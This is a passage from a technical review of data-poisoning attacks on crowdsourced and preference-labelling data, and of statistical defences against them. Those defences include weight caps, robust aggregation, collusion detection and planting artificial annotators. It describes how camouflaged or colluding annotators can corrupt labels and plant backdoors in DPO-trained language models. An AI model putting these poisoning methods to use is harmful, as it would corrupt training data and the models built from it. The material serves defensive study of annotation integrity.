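In *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the aggregation method. Their simulated attacker still saw honest labels and could also choose which items to label. They measured the share of initially correct labels that became wrong, because a count of all changes may include wrong labels that became correct.

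In their main comparison of eight aggregation methods, they added five malicious annotators to each dataset, each of whom labelled half of the items. The third column below is calculated from the dataset sizes.

| Task | Malicious share of annotators | Malicious share of labels | Honest labels per item | Correct labels overturned, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | 6% | 20% | 10 | 26% |
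| Textual entailment | 3% | 20% | 10 | 41% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 6% | 11% | 20 | 11% |
| Same product or not | 3% | 45% | 3 | 55% |

The attack took far more work than the small share of malicious annotators suggests. On the product data, each malicious annotator gave more than 4,000 labels, while the average honest annotator gave 142. A limit on how many labels one person may give would have prevented this, and the developer can set one without a statistical model.

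However, keeping the aggregation method secret offers little protection. Attacks designed for Dawid–Skene or a simpler related method worked nearly as well on other methods as attacks designed for those methods did, which is unsurprising because all of them reward agreement in some form.

### What is known about preference data

An annotator of preference data usually chooses between responses that someone else generated. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) says that arguably the most realistic threat is a malicious annotator who can change only the preference label. This attacker is limited because they can't add new comparisons, and changing a choice affects the trained model indirectly and in ways that are hard to predict, as *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) explains.

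Findings differ widely on how much bad data it takes to corrupt a model. *SAFER* (2025) reports an earlier result in which inserting 0.5% poisoned preference data gave DPO-trained models a backdoor, meaning a harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that an attacker who adds data may need a large poisoned set to mislead training on a fixed dataset. These findings can both be true because a backdoor leaves most of the model's behaviour unchanged. In MultiPref, 0.5% would be 52 comparisons, less than a third of what the average annotator labelled. One annotator would still have to outweigh three others there because each comparison has four labels, a protection that datasets with one label per comparison lack.

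Image data shows more clearly how little average accuracy reveals. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) reproduced an attack that changes 3% of the labels on 50,000 images. When test images from one class contained a trigger, the trained network gave 99.7% of them the attacker's chosen label, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by only about three percentage points. If the changed labels were spread evenly over otherwise perfect annotators, each annotator would still have an accuracy of 0.97.

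Defences for preference data are less developed. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* describes a gap in work on deliberate attacks against fixed preference datasets, where most existing methods assume random noise. A reliability model designed for noise may increase a camouflaged annotator's influence. In the RGPO method of Huang and colleagues, the proportional weights used in training limit this effect, since a score of 0.95 counts only 1.36 times as much as one of 0.70. But the Dawid–Skene model infers which response is better before training, and the ratio can be much larger in that step.

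### Which of the attackers' assumptions are realistic

The least realistic assumption is that the attacker sees everyone else's labels. Miao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could eavesdrop on the traffic between annotators and the server, which seems unlikely on a well-secured private platform. Tahmasebian and colleagues also doubt that attacks needing full knowledge are a realistic threat. Seeing the other labels would be easier for an insider, or on a project that publishes labels as they arrive.

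Partial access is more plausible. In Miao and colleagues' tests, camouflaged annotators still did more damage than inverters when the attacker knew the honest labels on only 30% of items. The targeted test by Tahmasebian and colleagues required no access to other people's labels, but it assumed that malicious annotators always know the right answer. That assumption is reasonable for matching products but less so for difficult comparisons between chatbot answers.

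An attacker can realistically control several accounts on an open platform with weak identity checks, but this is harder where a developer hires and interviews its annotators. Some platforms let annotators choose their items, but the developer can prevent this by assigning items at random. The most worrying realistic case is therefore probably a few competent annotators who care about one narrow topic, rather than an attacker who calculates the best response to every honest label.

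### Capping weights and checking influence

The simplest defence is to cap the weight of any one vote. Suppose the developer sets the cap at 1.39, the weight for an accuracy of 0.80. In the opening example, the share of targeted items labelled correctly rises from 0% to 34% with three honest annotators per item, from 55% to 81% with eight, and from 89% to 95% with twenty. Overall accuracy falls by about one percentage point with three or twenty honest annotators and three points with eight, because the cap also reduces the weight of excellent honest annotators.

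This seems a good trade when a few targeted errors could do serious harm. But the cap doesn't limit a group's combined weight. Three capped annotators who vote together have a combined weight of 4.16, so guaranteeing protection against groups requires the methods in the next section.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) tested a defence for numeric ratings that resembles the weight cap. Their data included texts rated for emotion from −100 to 100. When 10% of annotators were malicious, a method that gives more weight to annotators close to the consensus had an average squared error of 94 on the targeted texts, which corresponds to an error of roughly 10 points on the scale. Their first defence sorts the ratings of each item, splits them into four or five groups, takes the weighted average of each group and uses the median of those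 averages. A few extreme ratings then can't move the result far, whatever their weights. With two-choice labels, this would mostly return the majority's answer, so annotators' reliability would hardly affect the result.

Their second defence, an influence check, removes one annotator at a time, measures how much the results change per item that person labelled, and discards the annotators with the largest effect. This reduced errors more than the median did, but Fang and colleagues gave it the number of malicious annotators, which a real developer wouldn't know. Both defences weakened when a large share of annotators were malicious. At 30%, the median method still had a squared error of 14.6 on temperature forecasts, which corresponds to an error of nearly four degrees.

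Developers can't distinguish a camouflaged annotator from an excellent one by influence alone. In the opening example with three other annotators, removing either the camouflaged annotator or an honest one with an accuracy of 0.95, and taking a majority vote of the rest, would change 24% of the labels. Removing the camouflaged annotator would change 78% of the labels on the targeted items and 22% on the others, while removing the honest one would change about 24% on both. Developers should therefore compute influence separately for each topic and have someone read the comparisons whose labels change.

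### Reliability by topic and well-placed reference labels

Estimating reliability by topic can reveal the same pattern, but the estimate must leave out the annotator's own labels. Otherwise, in this example, the inferred labels would always match those of the camouflaged annotator, making that annotator appear perfect on the targeted topic. The camouflaged annotator would agree with the majority of the other three on about 2 of the 10 targeted comparisons, while an honest annotator with an accuracy of 0.95 would agree on 7 or 8.

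That honest annotator would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of agreeing on two or fewer. But for one with an accuracy of 0.70, the chance is about 1 in 100, so testing 227 such people on 20 topics would produce more than 40 false alarms. Comparing each person's result on a topic with their own record on other topics is better. Like the earlier tests for a favoured trait, this test works only if the developer has listed the right topic, and it is weaker on close comparisons.

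Reference labels avoid the need to trust the other annotators, but a small random test is likely to miss targeted errors. If an annotator gives wrong answers on 5% of items, 20 randomly chosen reference items have a 36% chance of including none of them, and a single mistake would look ordinary anyway. Chen and colleagues gave their simulated annotators ten random reference questions:

| Task | Malicious annotators' accuracy | Honest annotators' accuracy |
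|---|---|---|
| Order of events | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Textual entailment | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Same product or not | 0.91 | 0.79 |

They conclude that malicious annotators look better than honest ones on average, but this was true on only two of the four datasets. Where the malicious annotators did worse, the gap was still smaller than the typical chance variation in one person's score on ten questions, so the test could not have identified an individual.

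Reference labels are more useful when the developer concentrates them on topics where wrong preferences would do the most harm, such as advice on drug doses. If ten reference items cover the topic a camouflaged annotator is targeting, the annotator must either answer them honestly or fail all ten. Everyone can answer the same items, so the cost of the expert labels doesn't grow with the number of annotators. But the developer should replace the items regularly in case annotators learn to recognise them.

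An independent model can extend this check to items without reference labels. Dey and Islam looked for altered image labels by comparing each image's label with those of similar images. When they judged similarity with a network trained on the altered labels, the check ranked an altered label as more suspicious than an unaltered one 55% of the time, barely better than chance. With a network that had never seen those labels, it did so 97% of the time. For preference data, the equivalent would be a reward model trained on other people's choices, though it may not work as well on matters of judgment.

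In the same experiments, a rival method ranked the altered labels better on one pair of image classes but left the attack 2.6 times as successful after retraining. A developer should therefore test a defence by planting known errors, retraining the model on the labels the defence keeps, and measuring how the model behaves on the targeted topic.

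## Methods that tolerate arbitrary or colluding annotators

The models in earlier sections make assumptions about how both honest and bad annotators behave, and their estimates can be wrong when a bad annotator violates those assumptions. Other methods make assumptions only about the honest annotators and allow the rest to do anything, including collude. These methods aim to limit the harm in the worst case, even if they fit ordinary data less well. They require the analyst to assume a limit on the number of bad annotators or supply some trusted labels.

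### A majority with no unexplained agreement

Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, assume that at least n/2 + 2 of the n annotators are honest, meaning that each has a fixed accuracy above 0.5 on every two-choice item. The others can choose which items to get wrong and agree on a plan in advance, but they can't see the honest annotators' labels. On the earlier scale, where s = 2p − 1 and c measures agreement above chance, the agreement between annotators i and j is

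c_ij = s_i·s_j + 4·Cov_ij

Cov_ij is the covariance, across items, between annotator i's and annotator j's chances of error. It is positive if they tend to err on the same items. An annotator who is equally likely to err on every item has zero covariance with every other annotator, including members of a coordinated group. Coordination therefore distorts only the agreement rates between pairs of bad annotators.

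The algorithm uses this as follows:

1. Pick three annotators, treat them as honest, and estimate their accuracies with the agreement formula.
2. Use these to estimate everyone else's accuracy and the covariance of every pair.
3. Look for a group of at least n/2 + 2 annotators who beat chance and have covariances near zero with everyone.
4. Repeat with other trios, and keep the solution in which that group's covariances are smallest.

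If more than half the annotators are honest, a random trio is entirely honest at least one time in eight, so 35 random trios include at least one entirely honest trio with 99% probability.

In the earlier example with two copiers and three independent annotators, EM's solution leaves only the copiers free of unexplained agreement, while the correct solution leaves only the independent annotators free of it. Choosing the solution with the larger group free of unexplained agreement gives the right answer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this because it requires all five annotators to be honest. With 100 annotators, it requires 52 to be honest.

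The theorem also bounds the error of the estimates. If every measured agreement rate is within β of its true value, each estimated error rate is within a constant times β^(1/4) of the truth. β shrinks only with the square root of the number of shared items, so halving the bound takes 256 times as many items. Kleindessner and Awasthi report that the method clearly outperformed earlier ones on synthetic and real data when adversaries were present, so it probably needs much less data than the bound suggests.

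### Trimming the table of agreements

Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, start from the same table of agreement rates. For honest pairs c_ij = s_i·s_j, so dividing c_ij by s_j gives s_i, and every honest partner gives the same answer. A bad partner could give any number. The method assumes that each annotator shares items with at most F bad ones, and discards extreme answers:

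1. Take the absolute value of every c, and start with any positive guess for the size of each s.
2. For each annotator, divide each agreement score by the partner's current s.
3. Drop the F largest and F smallest results and average the rest. This is the annotator's new s.
4. Repeat until the values settle, then work out the signs and take a log-odds weighted vote.

This method recovers the honest annotators' accuracies if and only if the overlap between annotators is "robust" enough. Roughly, for any two disjoint groups of annotators, at least one group must have a member who shares items with at least 2F + 1 annotators outside that group, so that dropping 2F values still leaves one from outside.

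With random assignment, the tolerable share of bad annotators is about 1/(2 ln ln n) when the number of annotators, n, is large. This share falls towards zero very slowly as n grows. Ma and Olshevsky put it at 16% even if everyone on Earth were an annotator.

When simulated bad annotators were added to 17 public datasets, the method had lower error than majority vote and other established methods on 16 of them. On five larger datasets, it was the only method that coped when about half of the annotators were bad. The exception was a dataset whose ordinary annotators seemed unreliable to begin with. Without added adversaries, other methods sometimes did better, so the protection can reduce accuracy.

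The guarantee covers only the honest annotators' accuracy estimates. The method also estimates bad annotators' accuracies, but those estimates are not guaranteed to be low, and a camouflaged annotator may well get a high one. The method is therefore better suited to protecting the inferred labels than to deciding which annotators to flag.

### Penalties for disagreement

Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, aim to identify such annotators by giving each one a penalty based on the items where annotators disagree. For each of these items, the "soft" version of the penalty splits one point equally among everyone who answered A and another among everyone who answered B. On a 4–1 split, each member of the majority gets 0.25 and the dissenter gets 1. An annotator's score is their average penalty over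 the disputed items they labeled.

This can catch annotators who always give the same answer. Jagabathula and colleagues found that these made up about 30%, 17% and 9% of annotators in three real datasets. Flagging everyone who gave only one answer would be simpler, but when annotators choose their own items, some honest annotators may have seen only items whose true label was that answer.

The paper gives an exact condition for honest annotators to receive lower penalties on average than fixed-answer ones. With four labels per item and two equally common options, it works out as follows:

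| Average accuracy of honest annotators | Largest tolerable share of fixed-answer annotators |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 39% |

The soft version fails against a coordinated group. If four honest annotators answer an item correctly and five colluders answer it wrongly, each honest annotator gets a penalty of 0.25 and each colluder gets 0.20.

The "hard" version assigns each side's whole point to one annotator on that side, choosing annotators so that the points are spread as evenly as possible across the dataset. Suppose each of 1,000 items is labeled by four of 100 honest annotators, who never make mistakes, and by all five colluders, who always answer wrongly. The honest side's 1,000 points come to about 10 per person, while the colluders' 1,000 points come to 200 each. For each item, the algorithm then accepts the answer whose assigned annotator has fewer points, so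 it gets every label right.

If honest annotators never make mistakes, there is a limit to how many items k colluders can corrupt. The limit is the total charged to the 2k honest annotators who are charged the most when the colluders' labels are left out. In this example, five colluders could corrupt at most 100 of the 1,000 items, whatever their strategy. But the limit rises with each honest annotator who ever makes a mistake, and there is no guarantee if they all do, as in any real preference project.

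Suppose instead that the honest annotators in the example are right 80% of the time and the colluders attack only 40 items. The honest annotators then disagree with each other on more than half of the other items, so they average about 12 points each, while the colluders have about 8.

In tests on five real datasets without added adversaries, removing up to 10 annotators with high penalties improved the accuracy of six aggregation methods by 9.8% on average. This suggests that the removed annotators had made the aggregated labels less accurate, though not necessarily on purpose.

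### Why an honest minority can't be identified from labels alone

Most of these guarantees require an honest majority. A better algorithm couldn't remove this requirement, because a coordinated group can imitate honest annotators who are working from a different set of true answers. The proof compares two cases:

1. Let t be one list of answers to two-choice items and t′ another that differs from it on some of them. Divide the annotators into groups X and Y of any size.
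2. In the first case, t is the truth. The members of X are honest and make independent mistakes. The members of Y collude, and each labels exactly as an honest annotator would if t′ were the truth.
3. In the second case, t′ is the truth. The members of Y are honest, and those of X collude by labelling as if t were the truth.
4. Every possible table of labels has the same probability in both cases. A method that uses only the table must therefore behave in the same way in both.
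5. Wherever t and t′ differ, an answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other. So in at least one of the cases, the method gets half or more of those items wrong on average.

Assuming an honest majority helps because it rules out the possibility that colluders outnumber honest annotators. If they actually do, the assumption makes the method treat the colluders as reliable. Without the assumption, no analysis of the labels can determine which group is honest. Repeating items doesn't help, because colluders can also imitate honest mistakes.

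### What a few trusted labels add

Trusted labels break the symmetry between two groups of annotators because they come from outside both. Suppose an analyst has found the groups and inferred each one's answers. If an expert is always right, the expert's label on a single item where the groups differ shows which group to believe. If the expert is right 80% of the time, labels on 11 such items identify the right group about 99% of the time. The number of expert labels needed doesn't depend on how many annotators or items there are.

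The expert should label items on which the groups disagree. If the groups disagree on only 10% of items, a random sample would need about 110 items to include 11 useful ones. The expert should label the items after everyone else has finished, so that colluders can't adapt their answers.

Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, use one trusted annotator in much the same way. They allow honest annotators to have full confusion matrices with K options, as in the Dawid–Skene model. Each honest annotator's expected agreement with everyone else then depends on only K² numbers, the entries of that person's matrix weighted by how common each category is. Agreement among colluders need not follow this pattern. The method has four steps:

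1. Build the table of agreement rates, and separate its simple overall pattern from isolated irregularities.
2. Try to reproduce each annotator's column of the table by combining other people's columns, and use the results to divide the annotators into two clusters.
3. Trust the larger cluster, or the one that contains the trusted annotator.
4. Combine the other cluster's labels into the vote of a single artificial annotator, and run Dawid–Skene on this vote and the trusted cluster's labels.

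The method needs more than K² honest annotators, where K is the number of answer options. With two options, five honest annotators among 100 could in principle be enough if the analyst knows that one of them is honest. With the majority rule, the method can tolerate up to half of the annotators being dishonest. The paper does not prove that the clustering will succeed, and if the clustering groups the trusted annotator with the colluders, the method treats the colluders as honest.

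In a simulation, 60 annotators labelled 5,000 items with three options, and colluders gave the same wrong answer on half of the items. When the colluders were right on everything else, the method identified them almost perfectly, while the accuracy of ordinary EM fell quickly to about 0.5 as the share of colluders grew. The trusted-annotator version did better than the other methods for most shares of colluders.

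The method was worse at finding colluders who made ordinary mistakes on the items they weren't attacking. When these colluders made up 30% of annotators and attacked only a small share of the items, the method put everyone into one cluster and found no adversaries. Camouflaged annotators who care about one narrow topic can be expected to behave this way.

### Tolerating a dishonest majority

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, prove that a project selecting the best items from a large collection, such as the top tenth, can tolerate a dishonest majority of annotators if its manager rates some items. At least a share α of the annotators must be reliable, meaning that they err independently and roughly share the manager's ranking. An annotator who matches the manager's yes/no judgments 60% of the time still counts as reliable. The other annotators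 may collude and may know everyone's ratings.

The procedure relies on reliable annotators forming one large cluster. At most 1/α separate clusters can be that large, so the manager can check each one:

1. Give each annotator a random selection of items to rate.
2. Estimate which items each annotator would put at the top, including items that person hasn't rated. The estimate limits how much these lists can vary across annotators, which filters out noise.
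3. Have the manager rate some random items, and keep the share α of lists that score best on those ratings.
4. Average these lists to choose the final set.

Each list can contain only a fixed number of top items. Without this limit, a spammer could gain extra influence by giving the highest rating to a random half of the items when only a few deserve it.

Let β be the share of items to select and ε the acceptable loss in their average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. If there are as many annotators as items, the guarantee needs the following numbers of ratings, up to constants:

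- from each annotator: 1/(β·α³·ε⁴)
- from the manager: ln(1/(α·β·ε))/(β·ε²)

The number of ratings needed from the manager and from each annotator doesn't grow with the size of the project. Halving the share of reliable annotators barely changes the manager's work but requires eight times as many ratings from each annotator. With α = 0.4, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 780 ratings from the manager and 312,500 from each annotator. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the figure for annotators is probably higher than necessary, while the manager's is close to the minimum. The theorem is therefore useful mainly as proof that a modest amount of trusted work can replace an honest majority.

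For a project with 100 annotators, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Bad annotators tolerated | What the analyst must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Kleindessner and Awasthi | 48 | An upper limit on honest annotators' error rates |
| Ma and Olshevsky | About 16, by their own estimate | The most bad annotators anyone shares items with |
| Jagabathula and colleagues, soft penalty | 26, if they all give one fixed answer and honest accuracy is 0.8 | A cut-off for the penalty |
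| Traganitis and Giannakis, majority rule | Just under half, without a proof | Nothing further |
| Traganitis and Giannakis, trusted annotator | Up to 95 in principle, without a proof | One annotator known to be honest |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Any share below 100%, given enough ratings | The reliable share and some trusted ratings |

### Conditions that preference data would violate

The most immediate obstacle is that annotators in MultiPref share few comparisons. The average pair shares 2.4, whereas two annotators in the simulation by Traganitis and Giannakis shared about 200 items on average. For two annotators with an accuracy of 0.7, the true c is 0.16, but its measured absolute value averages about 0.5 when they share only two or three comparisons. The first step of Ma and Olshevsky's method would therefore treat noise as strong agreement.

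Giving all 227 MultiPref annotators the same 200 comparisons would take 45,400 labels, more than the dataset now contains. Another design would assign people at random to teams of 20 and give each team its own 200 comparisons. But Kleindessner and Awasthi's guarantee would hold only if every team had at least 12 honest members, and random assignment could put several colluders in the same team.

Preference comparisons also vary in difficulty, and many have no objective answer. Honest annotators therefore tend to err on the same items, and the methods can misclassify this as coordination. In the earlier example of length bias, two biased annotators have an agreement score of 0.34, but independent errors would give 0.25. Every honest pair then agrees more than independent errors would explain, so no majority satisfies Kleindessner and Awasthi's condition. A sincere minority would also look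 like a coordinated group. If the expert who provides trusted labels shares the majority's taste, those labels would count against the minority, so trusted labels should cover questions of fact.

A developer seldom knows how many annotators are bad. If Ma and Olshevsky's F is too low, the trimming leaves in some bad values. If it is too high, the method discards evidence from honest annotators and needs more overlap. A developer can run the method with several values of F and get trusted labels for the comparisons whose inferred answers change with F.

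## Deciding whom to flag and what to do next

A reliability estimate can be low for reasons unrelated to the annotator. The analyst should rule those reasons out before anyone looks at the annotators' names. If the analyst finds a result listed in the last column of the table, they should deal with it before flagging anyone.

| Step | What to do | Result that should stop the audit |
|---|---|---|
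| 1. Identifiers and overlap | Confirm that each code stands for one person and that shared items link everyone | Codes that mix people, or single labels with no other evidence to check them against |
| 2. Two models | Fit models with different assumptions, each from several starts | Equally good fits that trust different people, or models that disagree about who is worst |
| 3. Intervals | Compare each person's whole interval with the lowest acceptable accuracy | No interval lies entirely below that accuracy |
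| 4. Shared errors | Compare each pair's agreement with the model's prediction | A cluster that agrees far more than predicted |
| 5. Structured disagreement | Check whether low scorers agree with one another and repeat their own answers | Low scorers who hold a stable, shared view |
| 6. Reference labels | Have experts judge comparisons where low scorers differ from the inferred labels | Experts who side with the low scorers half the time or more |
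| 7. Action | Choose between lower weight, more labels, human review and removal | No evidence apart from the score, if the action is removal |

For preference data, Dawid–Skene and a model with shared scores are a good pair for step 2 because they draw on different evidence. Suppose each model ranks 1,000 annotators by estimated accuracy, and the two lists of the bottom 50 share only ten names. At least one list then contains 20 or more people who are not actually among the 50 least accurate.

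Examining the interval around each annotator's estimated accuracy comes before ranking them, because someone will rank last even if all annotators are equally accurate. If 1,000 annotators each had an accuracy of 0.75 and gave 20 labels, about 14 of them would still get 10 or fewer right by chance.

In step 6, experts should side with the inferred labels most of the time, even against good annotators. If the inferred labels are right 90% of the time, independently of the annotator's mistakes, experts will side with a random spammer on about 10% of disputed comparisons and with an honest annotator of accuracy 0.75 on about 25%. If experts side with the low scorers on close to 50%, the inferred labels are no better than the low scorers' labels on those comparisons.

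### A thousand annotators with 20 labels each

Suppose 950 of 1,000 annotators are honest and right 75% of the time, and the other 50 are random spammers. Each has given 20 two-choice labels, and the analyst knows every true answer. The table shows the results of flagging everyone at or below a given score.

| Correct labels, at most | Spammers flagged, of 50 | Honest annotators flagged, of 950 | Share of flags that are wrong | Chance that someone exactly at the cut-off is a spammer |
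|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13 | 1 | 7% | 89% |
| 9 | 21 | 4 | 15% | 74% |
| 10 | 29 | 13 | 31% | 48% |
| 11 | 37 | 39 | 51% | 24% |
| 12 | 43 | 97 | 69% | 9% |

With a cut-off of 10, the average score of a guesser, nearly a third of the flags are wrong and 21 spammers go unflagged. Only 1.4% of honest annotators score that badly, but they account for many of the flags because honest annotators outnumber spammers 19 to 1.

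The flagged people also differ widely in how likely they are to be spammers. Someone with exactly 10 correct labels is slightly more likely to be honest than not, while someone with 7 has a 96% chance of being a spammer. If wrongly dismissing an honest person is nine times as bad as keeping a spammer, the analyst should dismiss only people who are at least 90% likely to be spammers. Those are the people with 7 or fewer correct labels, who include about seven of the 50 spammers.

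### Two hundred labels, and what they miss

With 200 labels each, honest annotators average 150 correct and spammers 100. A cut-off of 125 correct labels gives less than one expected mistake of either kind in the whole group.

Testing everyone on 180 more labels would take 180,000 labels, though. Starting with a lenient cut-off and retesting takes far fewer. If the analyst retests only the 140 or so people who scored 12 or less, using 80 more labels each, and then flags those with 50 or fewer of the new labels correct, the audit finds about 43 of the 50 spammers and wrongly flags about one honest person. This takes about 11,200 extra labels.

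The near-perfect separation also depends on honest annotators being equally accurate. If 50 of them have an accuracy of 0.6, the cut-off of 125 flags about 39 of those 50 as well. More labels won't help, because these annotators really are less accurate. The developer has to decide whether weak but honest work is a reason to flag someone.

Suppose a coordinated group replaces 20 of the honest annotators. Each member answers 190 comparisons as an honest annotator would, but the group has agreed to give the same wrong answers on the other ten, which all of them label. Members average 142.5 correct answers, and the cut-off has only about a 6% chance of flagging any of them.

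That result assumes the true answers are known. If a model must infer them and the group wins the vote on those ten comparisons, the group's members average 152.5, above the honest annotators' 150. The calculation treats each person's score separately, so it leaves out the main evidence against the group, that its members make the same ten mistakes.

### Controlling the share of wrong flags

The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are wrong. In the 20-label example, it is about 31% at a cut-off of 10. An analyst can choose an acceptable rate first, then set the cut-off to meet it.

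The usual method for independent tests is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each cut-off, it multiplies the number of annotators by the probability that an honest one scores that low, then divides by the number flagged. It then uses the highest cut-off at which this ratio stays within the target. With 20 labels and a target of 10%, the ratio is about 7% at a cut-off of 8 and 16% at 9, so the procedure uses 8 and flags only a quarter of the spammers. It also requires the analyst to know how honest annotators score.

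Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, control the rate for one particular fault, a bias towards the left or right of the screen. They model annotator a's preference for the left-hand item i over the right-hand item j as

θ_i − θ_j + γ_a + noise

Here θ is an item's score, and γ_a is the annotator's position bias, which is zero for most people. Their method, a knockoff filter, works as follows:

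1. Give each annotator's bias term an artificial twin, called a knockoff. It has the same correlations with the rest of the model but no effect on the answers.
2. Fit the model with a penalty strong enough to hold every bias term at zero, then relax the penalty gradually.
3. Give the annotator a positive score if the real term becomes non-zero before its knockoff, and a negative score if the knockoff does so first. The earlier this happens, the larger the score.
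4. Find the smallest cut-off t at which (1 + the number of scores at or below −t) divided by (the number of scores at or above t) is within the target. Flag everyone who scores t or more.

If an annotator has no bias, the real term and the knockoff are equally likely to come first. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many unbiased annotators have large positive ones. With 30 scores above t and two below −t, the estimated share of unbiased annotators among the 30 is (2 + 1)/30, or 10%.

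The guarantee holds only if the number of labels is at least the number of items plus twice the number of annotators. MultiPref would meet this requirement, with about 42,000 labels and at most about 21,000 responses as items. A dataset with one label per comparison and two new responses in each comparison would not, because it has twice as many responses as labels.

Xu and colleagues tested the filter on 150 simulated annotators, 50 of whom let position decide 10–40% of their answers. With a 10% target, the filter found between 48 and 50 of them on average, and 9.7–12.6% of the flags were wrong. The error rate probably exceeded 10% in some tests because they used a looser version of step 4 that omits the added 1. They flagged only six people in one of their real datasets, and a 10% target can't produce a list of fewer than ten people when the 1 is included.

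On real comparisons of people's ages, the filter flagged 17 of 94 annotators. Some had chosen the same side every time, while one had chosen left 32 times and right 48 times. Correcting for the flagged annotators' bias brought the ranking closer to the true ages. In a study of image quality, every flagged annotator who always chose the same side had chosen the left. The researchers traced this to the platform, which selected the left button by default. When the form causes the bias, the best response includes fixing the form.

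A controlled rate applies to the whole list and is little evidence about any one person on it. In a comparison of universities, the filter flagged 36 of 340 annotators, including one who had made only one comparison, which is too few to show a habit. The filter also doesn't catch random spammers and inverters who don't favour a side, so it can't replace the rest of the audit.

### Reference questions and repeated questions

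To check an annotator of preference data, a developer can compare their answers with an expert's or ask them the same question twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, work out how much each check reveals. They assume that an annotator judges a comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. A careful annotator may still disagree with an expert, because people's preferences differ. The probability of agreement is

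1/2 + cη/2

For an expert check, c is the average of 4(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2), where p is the probability that a careful annotator prefers the first response and p_e is the probability that the expert does. For a repeated question, c is 1 − δ, where δ measures how often even a careful annotator answers the second time as if at random.

The table applies the formula to distinguishing a fully careful annotator from one who is careful 80% of the time, allowing a 5% chance of each kind of mistake. In the expert rows, the expert's preferences match those of careful annotators.

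| Check | Agreement if always careful | Agreement if careful 80% of the time | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, comparisons that split people 60–40 | 0.520 | 0.516 | About 170,000 |
| Expert, 80–20 | 0.680 | 0.644 | About 1,900 |
| Expert, 95–5 | 0.905 | 0.824 | About 190 |
| Repeat, δ = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.86 | About 110 |
| Repeat, δ = 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.74 | About 530 |

Liu and colleagues also calculated a lower bound on the errors of any expert check, even one that uses the true preference probabilities. On three of four preference datasets, reaching a reasonable error rate took 100–500 checked labels per annotator. The fourth, Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its comparisons have a clear winner. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, checking several hundred of them every week is impractical, and a developer with the money to do so might as well have the experts do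 the labelling.

Repeated questions look much cheaper, but whether they are depends on δ. Liu and colleagues simulated the errors of the repeated-question check using assumed values of δ, and didn't measure how consistent careful people are. The changes of mind that Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM and PluriHarms suggest that δ could be large on some tasks. A developer can estimate δ by repeating questions for a few annotators known to be careful.

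The model also accounts only for carelessness. Inverters give the same answer every time a question is repeated, so an audit also needs reference questions with verifiable answers. Most of these should be clear-cut, but some should be hard comparisons on sensitive topics.

### Testing the detector with artificial annotators

Published detection rates come from other people's data, but a developer can measure the rate on its own data by adding artificial annotators, running the whole audit and counting how many of them it flags. Each artificial annotator should label as many items as a real one and share items with other annotators in the same pattern.

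| Artificial annotator | How to make one | What an audit of average accuracy will probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Random spammer | Toss a coin for each label | Find it, given enough labels |
| Fixed-answer spammer | Always choose the left, or always the most common answer | Find the first, but may miss the second |
| Inverter | Reverse a good annotator's labels | Find it, unless inverters dominate |
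| Coordinated group | Give several annotators one list of answers for a set of shared items, and ordinary answers elsewhere | Miss it |
| Camouflaged annotator | Keep a good annotator's labels but reverse those on one topic | Miss it |
| Honest minority | Give a group the opposite taste on one trait, with ordinary mistakes | Flag it wrongly |

An artificial annotator based on a real person's labels should replace that person in the test data. If both stay in, they will agree on nearly everything, and the test will contain an unintended copier.

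Measuring wrong flags is harder, because some of the real annotators may be bad. One solution is to simulate a complete dataset from the fitted model with every annotator honest, so that every flag is a mistake. The analyst can then run the audit on the real data with and without the planted annotators, and have someone review any real annotators it flags only when the planted ones are present.

The number of bad annotators planted in a test should be realistic. Shejole and colleagues raised the number of spammers in five steps and averaged the results over ten random draws of spammers and ten starting points. This is a good way to find where a method fails, but a developer worried about a few saboteurs should also test with one, five or ten. Small tests are noisy, so they should be repeated. Finding 16 of 20 planted annotators gives a detection rate of 80%, give or take 18 percentage points.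 Combining ten such tests reduces the margin to about 6 points.

The spread of the labels offers another way to check a filter. Fleisig and colleagues point out that removing spammers who all give the same answer should make the remaining labels more varied, while removing random spammers should make them less varied. If a test includes only fixed-answer spammers and the filter makes the labels less varied, it is probably removing honest dissenters.

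A good result shows only that the audit can find the kinds of annotator the developer thought of. Real saboteurs may adapt to the checks, so the measured detection rate is probably too high.

### Software

Crowd-Kit, an open-source Python library, can do much of the model fitting. *Learning from Crowds with Crowd-Kit* (2021) describes the library's input as a table with columns for the task, the label and the worker. Fitting the Dawid–Skene model takes one line of code. The paper's example runs ten rounds of EM, which may be too few, so an analyst should increase the number until the estimates stop changing. The library also measures annotation quality, but it can't run a calculation across a cluster of computers.

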